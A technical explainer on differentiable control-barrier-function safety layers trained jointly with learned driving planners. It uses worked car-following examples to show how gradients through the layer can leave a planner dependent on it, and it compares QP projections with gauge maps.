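# Differentiable safety layers trained jointly with driving planners

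## The planner, the safety layer and what training might teach

A learned driving planner is a neural network that turns what a vehicle senses, either camera images or measured positions and speeds, into a driving command (an acceleration, a steering angle, or both). Engineers fit the network to data instead of writing its rules by hand, so there is no guarantee of how it will behave in situations missing from the data. One remedy is to place a safety layer after the planner. Many times a second, the layer solves a small optimization problem to find the command closest to the planner's own that satisfies a list of stated constraints. If the layer is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how its output changes with its inputs, engineers can train the planner and layer as a single network.

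Researchers hope that joint training will teach the planner to respect the constraints by itself. The planner may not learn this, because the safety layer at the end of the network keeps the vehicle safe whatever the planner proposes. A successful drive is therefore little evidence that the planner has learned the constraints.

### A car closing on a slower one

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) is 50 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), an early design for a trainable safety layer, uses the rule that the gap must not fall below the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds, which is 45 metres at this speed. The car has 5 metres to spare, but it is closing at 5 m/s, so the gap will reach the minimum in one second if neither vehicle changes speed.

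The planner now proposes to brake gently, at 0.5 m/s². This is the nominal command. The rule concerns distances and the command is an acceleration, so the layer uses a control barrier function (CBF) to turn the rule into a limit on acceleration. A CBF is a function of the state, here the spare distance, that stays non-negative as long as the state is safe. A condition attached to it limits how fast it may shrink, and the factor in that condition is the barrier gain. The lower the gain, the earlier the car must brake. With a gain of 0.4 per second, the condition requires braking of at least 1.7 m/s² here. The layer therefore replaces the planner's 0.5 with 1.7, the nearest value allowed, which becomes the executed command. The difference between the two commands, 1.2 m/s², is the correction size. The gap constraint is called active because it holds with equality and so determines the result.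 If the planner had proposed braking at 2.5 m/s², the layer would have passed the command on unchanged.

### How the planner learns

In imitation learning, the planner is trained to reduce the difference between its commands and those an expert gave in the same situations. The expert may be a human driver or a controller too slow to run in a car. Xiao and colleagues, for example, solved an optimal control problem offline and used the solutions as labels. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control*, took their labels from a predictive controller in a simulator and kept only its successful runs. That is a sensible choice, but such data contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

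Reinforcement learning uses no expert. The planner drives, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward at each step, such as a reward for progress along the route. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. The planner has to find good commands by trial and error, which includes collisions unless some protection prevents them.

### Where the layer stands during training

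The simplest arrangement is a post-hoc filter, where engineers train the planner alone and add the safety layer afterwards. The filter can be added to any planner without retraining, but the planner has not learned from the layer's corrections. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that, in robots that act on images and instructions, an intervention can push a policy trained by imitation away from the behaviour its demonstrations cover. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe a related problem called chattering, in which a controller repeatedly chooses actions that would break a constraint and the filter stops it each time. Behind the lorry, the car would brake, gain a little room, speed up and brake again.

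A second arrangement keeps the layer's settings fixed but runs the layer during training, so the planner learns from the consequences of the executed command. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of doing this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The layer can be treated as part of the environment, so that dangerous commands appear to the learning algorithm to have mild effects. Alternatively, the layer can be the last stage of the policy, with the training signal passing back through it. Both execute the same command for a given proposal, but they give the planner different information about that proposal.

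In the third arrangement, the layer's parameters also change during training. Xiao and colleagues argued that a fixed quadratic program (QP), an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, could limit what the whole system learns. In the car-following case, their network outputs both a reference acceleration and a barrier gain, so the layer's strictness varies with the situation. The layer's parameters can also be learned without sending gradients through the layer. In *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots, the filter is a learned function trained from stored experience while the task policy learns to act through it.

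The word "differentiable" in a system's name does not show which arrangement it uses. Xiong and colleagues' layer can learn its barrier gains, its friction reserve and how heavily it penalizes corrections to the front wheels relative to the rear, but in their reference configuration these stay fixed while the planner trains. Here, "joint training" covers both the second and third arrangements, because the layer shapes the planner in both.

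### Three things joint training could produce

The planner may internalize the constraints, so that its nominal commands already satisfy them. Behind the lorry, it then brakes at 1.7 m/s² or harder on its own, and the layer leaves the command unchanged. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aimed for this in *CBF-RL* with a humanoid robot, using a filter during training and none afterwards.

The planner may instead stay dependent on the safety layer. It goes on proposing 0.5 m/s², or even proposes to accelerate, and the layer corrects the command each time. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that carry objects together with people, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe this as the risk of training behind a filter. A dependent planner can still be good at everything the constraints leave open, such as comfort or choice of lane.

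The planner and the safety layer may instead adapt to each other until each works only with the other. For example, the barrier gain might drift upward during training, so that the layer intervenes late, while the planner learns to brake slightly early to compensate. Together they would match the expert. If a stricter layer were then used with the same planner, the car would drop far back, leaving gaps that were rare in training. The original layer would brake late and hard if it were paired with a different planner. Adaptation can also be deliberate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter", and its method relies on keeping the same filter from training to deployment.

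Four measurements can help show which of these has happened. Correction size and the proposal violation rate can be measured directly on the running system. The proposal violation rate, which Li and colleagues use, is the share of nominal commands that would break at least one constraint if executed. The removal test runs the trained planner without the layer. The retuning test keeps the planner fixed and changes the layer's gains, margins or constraints.

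| Outcome | Correction size | Proposal violation rate | Removal test | Retuning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalization | Near zero | Near zero | Driving stays safe | Looser settings change little; tighter ones bring corrections |
| Dependence | Large near hazards | High near hazards | Violations appear where the layer used to act | Executed commands follow the new settings |
| Mutual adaptation | Small or large | Low or high | Driving gets worse, often in more than safety | Driving gets worse even under reasonable settings |

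If the safety layer leaves safe commands unchanged, it corrects a proposal exactly when that proposal violates a constraint. The first two measures therefore differ only in that the first measures how large the corrections are and the second how often they occur. A planner that often exceeds the limit slightly is closer to internalizing the constraint than one that rarely exceeds it but proposes full throttle when it does.

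Both numbers also depend on which situations the car has encountered. With the layer switched on, the car seldom reaches a dangerously short gap, so a low violation rate describes the planner only in situations that the layer allowed. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) point out in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that a filter hides the consequences of unsafe actions and keeps near-collision states out of the training data. Without the layer, one small error can bring the car to a gap that the planner was never trained to handle. The removal test detects this problem, which the proposal violation rate can miss.

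When the safety layer's gains are trainable, the constraint that defines a violation changes during training. A falling violation rate may then mean either that the planner's proposals have become safer or that the constraint has loosened. Distinguishing the two requires scoring the proposals against a fixed constraint.

A planner that has internalized a safety rule can still do badly on the retuning test when the rule is tightened. If it has learned to keep a following time of 1.8 seconds and engineers raise the minimum to 2.5, its proposals will break the new rule, even though the original training did not fail. The test is good at separating dependence from mutual adaptation, because a planner that merely depends on the layer leaves safety to it, and the car takes on the layer's new behaviour.

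### Why good driving fits all three

In the lorry example, three planners might propose braking at 1.7 m/s², braking at 0.5 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s². With the safety layer in place, all three cars brake at 1.7 m/s². They therefore follow the same path, earn the same reward and receive the same imitation loss if it is computed on the executed command. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The projection maps many unsafe commands to one safe command, so the reward does not depend on how far the proposal was from safe. Differentiating through the layer does not by itself solve the problem, because at an active constraint the gradient loses the component that would move the planner's proposal towards safety.

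In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved a general theorem about a perfect safety filter, which alters a command only if the command would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can be kept safe indefinitely. If a policy is optimal in the environment as modified by this filter, the policy and filter together earn as much long-run reward as the best safe policy could. The guarantee holds whether the policy's raw commands are safe everywhere or unsafe at every hazard. Oh and colleagues present this as good news, and it is for anyone who intends to keep the filter. But it also means that a high score with the filter on measures the planner and filter together, and doesn't show whether the planner's own commands are safe.

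Designers can break the tie by also scoring the planner's proposal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a term proportional to the squared size of the correction, so the planner that proposed accelerating now receives less reward than the one that braked. Xiong and colleagues compare the nominal steering with the expert's, and when its predicted risk is too far above the expert's, they also pull it towards the layer's output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classes such additions as filter-aware learning, an integration pattern distinct from only filtering during training. If a jointly trained planner internalizes its constraints, the cause may therefore be an added penalty rather than the differentiable layer.

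### When the difference matters

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that dependence on the filter is no problem as long as the filter also runs after training, and Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. They are right for a car whose safety layer always runs, always has correct information and never changes, and for such a car the three outcomes are equally good. How much the difference between the outcomes matters depends on how often those conditions fail.

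A safety layer can fail outright, because it has to solve an optimization problem at every control step using position and speed estimates from noisy sensors. Yang and colleagues cite limited computing power and poor state estimates as reasons to avoid a runtime filter on humanoid robots. Even a layer that runs correctly may have no safe action available. Gadipudi and colleagues note that a system controlled through its acceleration can reach states in which no available acceleration satisfies the constraint, and they relax the constraint there with a penalty. If the lorry in the example had cut in 20 metres ahead instead of 50, the rule would require braking at more than 8 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road. A planner that keeps its distance without the layer's help has some protection in both situations, while a planner that relies on the layer has none when the layer fails and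 more often comes close to situations the layer can't correct.

Engineers routinely retune safety layers. For example, a manufacturer may want a longer following time in winter, or a regulator may require one. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) presents a robot-hand filter with adjustable strength, which operators set at deployment. Its designers varied the strength throughout the filter's training so that one network would cover the whole range. A planner trained behind a layer with a single setting lacks that variation in its training. Changing the list of constraints is even harder in BarrierNet, because its designers have to fix the number of constraints before training starts.

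What the planner learned in training also matters when the system is moved to another vehicle. *CrossSafe* (2026) studies a similar problem for robots by training safety filters on some bodies and evaluating them on others as well. In a car, much of the safety layer is a physical model. Xiong and colleagues' layer includes the vehicle's mass, tyre stiffness and road friction, and an engineer fitting it to a heavier van can enter new values. The planner has no such values to change. A planner that depended on the old layer may transfer rather well, because the new layer supplies the new limits. A planner that internalized the constraints keeps the old car's limits, which may be too generous for the van. If the planner and layer adapted to each other, the engineer has the least guidance, because correcting the layer's physics changes the layer that the planner was trained to work with.

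## How a barrier layer computes a safe command

To turn a rule about the vehicle's state into a limit on the command, a barrier layer needs a model of how commands move the vehicle and a function that measures how far the vehicle is from breaking the rule.

### From a gap to a limit on acceleration

The model gives the rate at which the vehicle's state x changes under a command u:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

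Here f(x) is the change that happens whatever the command is, and g(x)u is the change that the command causes. Engineers call such a model control-affine because the command u appears only to the first power, multiplied by g(x), which depends on the state. When a car with speed v follows a leader with speed v₀, the gap d between them changes at the rate v₀ − v, and v changes at the rate u, the car's acceleration. Steering fits this form less easily because the steering angle affects the car's path through sines and tangents. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, put a barrier layer in a car that drives by camera. To make the driving smooth, they made the steering rate the command and the steering angle part of the state, which also helps keep the model affine.

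The designer then writes down the control barrier function (CBF), b(x). For the 1.8-second following rule it is

b = d − 1.8v

Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, the leader at 15 m/s, and the gap is 40 metres. The rule requires 36 metres, so b = 4.

Differentiating shows how acceleration changes b:

db/dt = (v₀ − v) − 1.8u

The first term is the rate at which the gap changes, here −5 m/s because the gap is shrinking. The second term accounts for the longer gap a faster car needs. Accelerating at 1 m/s² adds 1.8 metres to the required gap every second.

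The barrier condition then reads

db/dt ≥ −pb

The factor p is the barrier gain. If b obeys this condition at every moment, then after t seconds at least b(0)e^(−pt) of the margin remains. This lower bound shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. With p = 1 per second, at least about 1.5 of the 4 metres remain after one second, and with p = 2, at least about 0.5. The general definition of a CBF also allows other functions of b in place of pb, provided they are class K functions, which equal zero at b = 0 and strictly increase from there.

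With the example's numbers the condition becomes −5 − 1.8u ≥ −4p, or

u ≤ (−5 + 4p)/1.8

For p = 1 the car must brake at 0.56 m/s² or harder. For p = 2 it may accelerate at up to 1.67 m/s², even though it is closing on a slower car. The 2021 BarrierNet preprint reverses the speed difference in its version of the constraint. This is presumably a misprint, because it would allow the car to accelerate at 5 m/s² towards the slower leader when p = 1.

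A higher gain delays braking, but the layer still enforces the rule. Suppose the planner keeps proposing more acceleration than the layer allows. With p = 1, the car brakes from the start, peaking at about 1.4 m/s² after one second. With p = 2, it speeds up for a fifth of a second, then brakes harder, at up to 1.8 m/s². In both cases the gap settles towards the required minimum. BarrierNet's designers made the gain trainable to avoid needlessly early braking. In the 2023 journal version, Xiao and colleagues describe classical CBFs as usually "overly conservative".

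### Rules that the command affects only indirectly

In the example, the acceleration u appears after one differentiation because the rule contains the car's speed, so the constraint has relative degree one. If the rule instead required a gap of at least 10 metres at any speed, b would be d − 10 = 30. Its rate of change would be v₀ − v = −5, which does not contain u, so no choice of acceleration would change it immediately. Differentiating again gives a₀ − u, where a₀ is the leader's acceleration, so this constraint has relative degree two. The obstacle constraint in the camera-driven car of Xiao and colleagues, which keeps the car outside a disk drawn around another vehicle, also has relative degree two.

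A higher-order CBF deals with the delay by applying the barrier condition in stages:

ψ₁ = db/dt + p₁b

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + p₂ψ₁ ≥ 0

The layer enforces only the second line, which contains the command. By the same exponential argument as before, this keeps ψ₁ non-negative, which in turn keeps b non-negative. If both gains are 0.2 and the leader holds its speed, then ψ₁ = −5 + 0.2 × 30 = 1, and the second line becomes −u − 1 + 0.2 ≥ 0, so the car must brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder. With both gains at 0.5, it may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s².

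With the extra stage, the layer needs more data and its guarantee covers fewer starting states. The limit now depends on the leader's acceleration, so the layer needs a known or assumed value for it. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², the limit drops by 3 m/s². The guarantee also holds only if ψ₁ starts non-negative. With p₁ = 0.1, ψ₁ is −5 + 3 = −2, so the guarantee does not cover a car that starts in this state, even though its gap is four times the minimum.

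Some systems need more than two stages. In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a trainable layer similar to BarrierNet, aiming to make it work in new environments. The layer uses exponential CBFs, a higher-order type with proportional terms. They tested it on double and quadruple integrators, simple models in which integrating the command two or four times gives the position.

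### BarrierNet's quadratic program

A limit usually leaves many commands to choose from. BarrierNet picks one by solving this QP:

minimize ½uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu

subject to the barrier condition for each rule, with gains p(z), and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here z is the network's input, either measured states or a camera image. The upstream network computes H, F and the gains from z, and the QP computes the executed command from these and the vehicle's state. In a variant, H, F and the gains are trainable numbers that do not depend on z. Because H is positive definite, the cost has a single minimum at u = −H⁻¹F, which is the planner's nominal command. The layer executes this command if it satisfies the constraints.

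The following car has one command, so H can be 1 and F the negative of the nominal acceleration. The QP then returns the smaller of the nominal command and the limit. If the planner proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², a gain of 1 leads to braking at 0.56 m/s², a correction of 1.06 m/s², whereas a gain of 2 leaves the proposal unchanged. The planner can therefore avoid a correction at a given moment by changing its proposal or by raising the gain.

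With two or more commands, H also determines how the layer divides a correction among them. Suppose the commands are acceleration and steering towards an obstacle, both in scaled units. Their sum must not exceed zero, and the proposed value of each is 1. If H weights them equally, the layer reduces both to 0. If H weights changes to acceleration four times as heavily, the result is 0.6 for acceleration and −0.6 for steering, so the car steers away and keeps more of its acceleration. The network can therefore learn which command counts as "closest", and engineers who measure the size of a correction have to state which weights they used.

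In BarrierNet, designers write b, f and g by hand before training, and the network learns only the cost and the gains. Xiao and colleagues note that one could also train the exponents inside the class K functions, but warn that this may make the system less stable because the functions are more sensitive to their exponents than to their coefficients.

Each constraint is connected to particular outputs of the upstream network, so the number of constraints must stay fixed even as the number of nearby vehicles changes. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose to plan for a maximum number of obstacles, cover each with a large disk and sort the disks by distance from the car. Unused disks go at the side of the road, where they help keep the car from leaving it. Their experiments involved one obstacle at a time, so they did not test the scheme in dense traffic.

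### Differentiating through the optimization

Training through the layer requires its derivatives, but a QP with inequality constraints has no general solution formula to differentiate. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) instead obtains the derivatives by implicit differentiation of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that any solution must satisfy.

For the following car, write u_nom for the nominal command and h for v₀ − v + pb, so that the constraint reads 1.8u ≤ h. The KKT conditions introduce a multiplier λ, which is zero or positive and measures how strongly the constraint pushes on the solution:

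(u − u_nom) + 1.8λ = 0

λ(1.8u − h) = 0

The second equation requires either that λ = 0, in which case the layer passes on the nominal command, or that 1.8u = h, in which case the constraint is active. With u_nom = 0.5 and p = 1, the constraint is active, u = −0.56 and λ = 0.59.

If the inputs change by small amounts, both equations must still hold, so the changes themselves must satisfy

du − du_nom + 1.8dλ = 0

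(1.8u − h)dλ + λ(1.8du − dh) = 0

When the constraint is inactive, λ is zero and 1.8u − h is nonzero, so the second line gives dλ = 0 and the first gives du = du_nom. When the constraint is active, 1.8u − h is zero and λ is positive, so the second line gives du = dh/1.8, which does not depend on du_nom. The derivatives for the example with p = 1 are as follows.

| Input to the layer | Effect on executed command, constraint inactive | Effect on executed command, constraint active |
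|---|---|---|
| Nominal command | 1 | 0 |
| Barrier gain | 0 | b/1.8 = 2.22 |
| Estimated gap | 0 | p/1.8 = 0.56 |
| Estimated speed of the leader | 0 | 1/1.8 = 0.56 |

The entry for the gain agrees with the earlier calculation, in which raising p from 1 to 2 moved the limit from −0.56 to 1.67. Suppose the expert in the training data braked at only 0.2 m/s² here. The layer then brakes 0.36 m/s² too hard, and a step of gradient descent raises the gain towards 1.16, the value at which the limit equals the expert's command. The step leaves the nominal command at +0.5, because that command does not affect the error. The gain's effect is proportional to b, so it shrinks as the car approaches the minimum gap and disappears when b reaches zero.

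With several commands, an active constraint removes only part of the nominal command's gradient. In the two-command example with equal weights, raising both nominal commands by the same amount does not change what the vehicle executes. If one is raised and the other lowered by the same amount, the executed commands change by that full amount.

The general method works the same way for any number of commands and constraints, collecting the small changes in one system of linear equations. Amos and Kolter observed that a common type of QP solver factorizes essentially the same matrix while finding the solution, so the gradients take almost no extra computation. Their solver averaged 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor for a batch of 128 random problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints. Gurobi, a commercial solver running on an ordinary processor, took 4.7 seconds. The amount of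 computation grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, which matters little for a driving layer with two commands and a handful of rules.

Amos and Kolter also proved that the solution has a derivative for almost all inputs, provided the quadratic objective is strictly convex and no equality constraint is redundant. In the car-following example, the derivative jumps from 1 to 0 when the nominal command exactly equals the limit. Training software has to use 0, 1 or a value between them at that point, as it does at the kinks in ordinary neural networks.

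They also report that different parameters can describe the same QP, so training can change the parameters without changing the result, and that such layers need more tuning than usual. In BarrierNet, for example, multiplying H and F by the same positive number does not change the executed command.

OptNet layers can learn constraints as well as objectives. Amos and Kolter trained a network on 9,000 solved four-by-four Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules, and it learned most of the constraints. A driving layer that learned its constraints this way could learn wrong ones. BarrierNet can offer a guarantee because training can change how the vehicle may approach the boundary of the safe states, but not which states count as safe.

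### The safety theorem and its conditions

BarrierNet's guarantee comes from a theorem about higher-order CBFs, which Xiao and colleagues restate for driving. If b and the intermediate functions, such as ψ₁, are all non-negative at the start, they stay non-negative under any controller that satisfies the barrier condition at every moment and whose commands are Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps. A BarrierNet satisfies the barrier condition whenever its QP has a solution. The guarantee therefore holds even if the upstream network has learned nothing useful, but it depends on several conditions that a real car meets only approximately.

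One assumption is that the vehicle model is correct. Suppose the following car has used up its margin, so b = 0, while still closing at 5 m/s. The layer commands braking at 2.78 m/s², which would hold b at zero. If worn brakes deliver only 80 per cent of that, b falls at 1 metre per second and the car breaks the rule. The barrier condition limits the violation because it becomes stricter when b is negative. If the car is one metre beyond the limit, with p = 1 and the same closing speed, the layer commands 3.33 m/s².

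The layer also needs an accurate estimate of the state. In the original example, with a gap of 40 metres and p = 1, the car has to brake at 0.56 m/s². If its sensors report 42 metres, the layer allows it to accelerate at 0.56 m/s². Overestimating the leader's speed by 2 m/s has the same effect. A higher gain makes the layer more sensitive to errors in the gap, since each metre of error moves the acceleration limit by p/1.8, but not to errors in the leader's speed. If the network learns a higher gain, the car drives less cautiously and depends more on accurate distance measurements.

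The gains must be positive, and Xiao and colleagues also require them to be continuously differentiable. The higher-order condition uses the rate of change of ψ₁, which includes the rate of change of p₁ because ψ₁ contains p₁. If a gain jumped between one camera image and the next, its rate of change would be undefined at the jump. The theorem sets no upper limit on the gains. With exact arithmetic and unlimited braking force, a very high gain is as safe as a low one, because the car can always brake at the last instant.

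The condition has to hold continuously, but a computer solves the QP at intervals and keeps the command fixed in between. With p = 2 in the original example, the layer allows acceleration at 1.67 m/s². Under this command, b initially falls at 8 m/s, 5 from the closing gap and 3 from the growing required distance. If the car kept the command for half a second, b would fall from 4 to −0.2 metres, even though the command met the condition with equality when the layer computed it. With an update every tenth of a second, b would still be 3.2 metres at the next update. Engineers call violations that arise between updates inter-sampling effects. High gains make them worse, since the margin can disappear within one interval if p is as large as the number of updates per second.

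Xiao and colleagues ran into these limits in simulation. The car crashed in 3 per cent of runs even when they gave their trained system the obstacle's true position instead of its own camera estimate. They suggested a mismatch between the model and the simulated dynamics, together with inter-sampling effects, as possible causes, but did not separate the two, so it is unclear which condition failed.

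### When no command satisfies the constraints

The remaining condition is that the QP has a solution, which can fail in ordinary traffic. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 36 metres behind a stopped vehicle, so that b = 0. The barrier condition becomes −20 − 1.8u ≥ 0, and the car must brake at 11.1 m/s² or harder. Most cars cannot brake that hard even on a dry road. Changing the gain does not help, because the gain multiplies b, which is zero. No command then satisfies both the barrier condition and the brake limits, so the QP is infeasible and produces no command for the car and no gradient for training.

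A crash can still be avoidable when the QP is infeasible. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop this car after 25 metres, 11 metres short of the obstacle, although it would break the headway rule on the way. Sometimes the car could even keep the rule. If the same car is 41 metres behind the stopped vehicle, then b = 5, and with p = 1 the condition requires braking at 8.3 m/s². The QP is infeasible if the brakes can deliver only 7 m/s². Yet braking at 7 m/s² from that moment on would keep the gap at least about a metre above the minimum throughout.

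Raising the gain to 2 initially lowers the required braking to 5.6 m/s², but the requirement grows as the margin shrinks. If the car brakes only as hard as the layer requires, the requirement passes 7 m/s² after about a third of a second, and the QP becomes infeasible. A network that learns its gains from one moment's error at a time receives no direct information about this later infeasibility.

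Strictly speaking, the headway function is not a CBF for a car with limited brakes, because the definition requires that some available command satisfy the condition in every safe state. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) assume that a valid CBF is given and acknowledge that finding one can be difficult. For the following car, a designer could subtract the square of the closing speed divided by twice the maximum braking from the headway function. Full braking would then always satisfy the condition if the leader doesn't brake, but the car would have to keep a greater distance. With maximum braking of 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s would need to be at least 61 metres from a stopped vehicle instead of 36.

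Xiao and colleagues found that infeasible QPs arise easily during training, when the network's gains are still poor. They therefore propose choosing expert labels that strictly satisfy the safety constraints and command limits, relaxing or removing the limits during training, and restoring them afterwards. They expect a converged network's QPs to be feasible, but accept that an unfamiliar input could still produce an infeasible one. For that case, they cite earlier work that derives a condition on the state and gains under which a solution exists, and enforces that condition with an additional CBF.

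Removing the limits lets training continue, but the layer can then correct a late or poor proposal with braking that no real car could deliver. The executed command still matches the expert's, so the loss doesn't reflect that the proposal would have made the optimization problem infeasible on the road. The network then learns about the brakes' limits only from the expert's labels.

### Reaching the safe set without a projection

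Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, proposed a layer that maps a simple set onto the safe set instead of projecting the nominal command onto the safe set. They developed it for batteries and wind turbines that help keep a power grid's frequency steady, where solving an optimization problem at every step may take too much computation.

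In their design, the network's last activation confines its output v to a box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. A gauge map then sends each point of the box to a point of the safe set. It preserves the direction from the centre and the relative distance to the edge, so an output halfway to the edge of the box lands halfway to the edge of the safe set. If the safe set consists of all w that satisfy the linear constraints Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ, with the origin in its interior, the map is

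G(v) = (‖v‖/γ(v))v, with γ(v) = maxᵢ(Fᵢ·v/gᵢ)

where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute coordinate of v. Computing this takes a few multiplications and a maximum.

For the following car, suppose the available accelerations run from −6 to 3 m/s². With p = 1, the safe ones run from −6 to −0.56, centred at −3.28. A network output of 0 becomes −3.28, 0.5 becomes −1.92, and 1 becomes −0.56. Different outputs always give different commands, so the map avoids the action aliasing of a QP. Tabas and Zhang proved that the map is one-to-one in general and that a suitably trained network can approximate any policy that chooses only safe actions. They call the resulting policy differentiable. Their follow-up, *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022), uses the more cautious "subdifferentiable", which allows for kinks where the maximum switches from one constraint to another.

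The map's centre must be a point in the interior of the safe set. Tabas and Zhang obtained this point from a linear controller already known to be safe. Yang and colleagues extended the method to CBFs and nonlinear vehicles, for which such a controller may be hard to find. They instead used the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the safe set. Finding it requires solving a linear program at every step, so their version still involves optimization, but the problem is simpler than a QP.

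They compared the two kinds of layer in a car-following task with the same 1.8-second rule and in a task where two aircraft had to avoid each other. Both layers kept the vehicles safe. Each result is an average over five random starting states.

| Task and layer | Cost of the trajectory | Training time per epoch | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, QP | 258.3 | 11.0 s | 0.35 s |
| Car following, gauge map | 270.9 | 8.3 s | 0.28 s |
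| Aircraft, QP | 1900.7 | 133.0 s | 1.30 s |
| Aircraft, gauge map | 2157.8 | 101.5 s | 0.74 s |

The gauge map was faster and the QP drove somewhat better, though five starting states are too few to confirm the 5 per cent difference in the car-following task. Finding the centre took 0.26 of the gauge map's 0.28 seconds of solve time for the car and 0.69 of its 0.74 seconds for the aircraft, so its speed advantage should be much larger where a safe centre is available in advance. The QP may have driven better because good driving often means staying right at the limit. A QP moves any proposal beyond the limit back to the limit, while a network whose last activation is a hyperbolic tangent approaches the edge of the box but never reaches it.

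A gauge map depends on the same vehicle model, state estimates and frequent updates as a QP, and it also fails when the safe set is empty or has shrunk to a single point. With a gauge map, however, the network outputs a position within the safe set, whereas with a QP it outputs an acceleration. The output of 0.5 that became braking at 1.92 m/s² would become braking at only 0.25 m/s² if the gain were 2, because the safe set would be larger. A planner trained with a gauge map therefore has no nominal command to compare with the executed one or send directly to the vehicle, so its proposal violation rate and a removal test are both undefined.

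## What the gradients can teach the planner

If the training loss compares only the executed command with the expert's, a change in the planner's nominal command can reduce the loss only if it changes the executed command. An active constraint stops the executed command from changing in some directions, so the planner gets no gradient from the loss in those directions.

### The Jacobian of an exact projection

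Suppose the layer returns the command u closest to the nominal command u_nom, subject to linear constraints. Write the active constraints as Gu = h, with one constraint per row, and assume that no row is a combination of the others. The KKT conditions are then

(u − u_nom) + Gᵀλ = 0

Gu = h

Now let the nominal command change slightly while the constraints stay the same. Implicit differentiation gives

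du = du_nom − Gᵀdλ

G du = 0

Multiplying the first line by G and using the second gives dλ = (GGᵀ)⁻¹G du_nom, and therefore

du = J du_nom, with J = I − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the executed command with respect to the nominal one. The rows of G are normal (perpendicular) to the constraint boundaries. J removes any change in those directions and preserves tangential changes, which run along the boundaries. Because J is symmetric, it does the same to the loss gradient passed back to the planner. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the same matrix as NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the tangential directions.

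In the earlier two-command example, acceleration and steering may sum to at most zero, so when the planner proposes 1 for each, the layer executes 0 for each. Suppose the expert chose −0.5 for acceleration and 0.1 for steering. The gradient of half the squared error is then 0.5 for acceleration and −0.1 for steering. Its normal part is 0.2 for both commands, and its tangential part is 0.3 for acceleration and −0.3 for steering. Only the tangential part reaches the planner, so training with a fixed layer ends with proposals of 0.7 and 1.3, which the layer turns into −0.3 and 0.3. The proposals still sum to 2, and each executed command is still 0.2 above the expert's, although the planner could match the expert exactly by proposing the expert's commands.

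Each additional independent constraint that becomes active removes another direction. With two commands and two such constraints, J is zero, so the planner receives no gradient from that moment of driving. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this happens at the corners of a safe set.

If the boundary is curved, even the tangential part of the gradient shrinks. A tyre's grip, for example, limits combined braking and cornering to roughly a circle. If the circle has a radius of 8 m/s² and the planner proposes a combined acceleration of 10 m/s², the general formula of Gros and colleagues reduces the tangential gradient to 80 per cent of its original size. At 16 m/s², it is halved. The planner therefore learns less from more extreme proposals, even about the directions the boundary leaves open.

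### A perfect fit from an unsafe proposal

In the earlier car-following example, the car drives at 20 m/s behind a leader at 15 m/s, with a spare distance b of 4 metres and a barrier gain p of 1. The planner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², while the expert braked at 1 m/s². The layer executes −0.56 m/s², so the car brakes 0.44 m/s² less than the expert did. The derivative of the executed command is 0 with respect to the proposal and 2.22 with respect to the gain.

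With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 0.44 × 0 = 0 for the proposal and 0.44 × 2.22 = 0.99 for the gain, so gradient descent lowers the gain and leaves the proposal at +1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step roughly halves the remaining error. The gain settles at 0.8, where the limit (−5 + 4 × 0.8)/1.8 equals the expert's −1 and the loss is zero. The correction has grown from 1.56 to 2 m/s², so by that measure training has made the planner more dependent on the layer.

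If engineers had fixed the gain at 1, the error would have stayed at 0.44 no matter how long they trained on this example.

### Many pairs of proposal and gain fit the same data

The layer executes the smaller of the proposal and the limit, so it reproduces the expert's −1 when either the gain is 0.8 and the proposal is at least −1, or the proposal is −1 and the gain is at least 0.8. A proposal of +1 with a gain of 0.8 therefore has the same loss as a proposal of −1 with a gain of 2. Without the layer, the first proposal would make the car accelerate towards its leader, while the second would make it brake as the expert did.

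The proposal and gain that training finds depend on where it starts, and the planner learns more when the safety layer starts out loose. With an initial proposal of 0 and a gain of 2, the limit is +1.67 and the constraint is inactive, so the gradient goes to the proposal, which falls to −1 while the gain stays at 2. With the same initial proposal and a gain of 1, the gradient goes to the gain and the proposal stays at 0.

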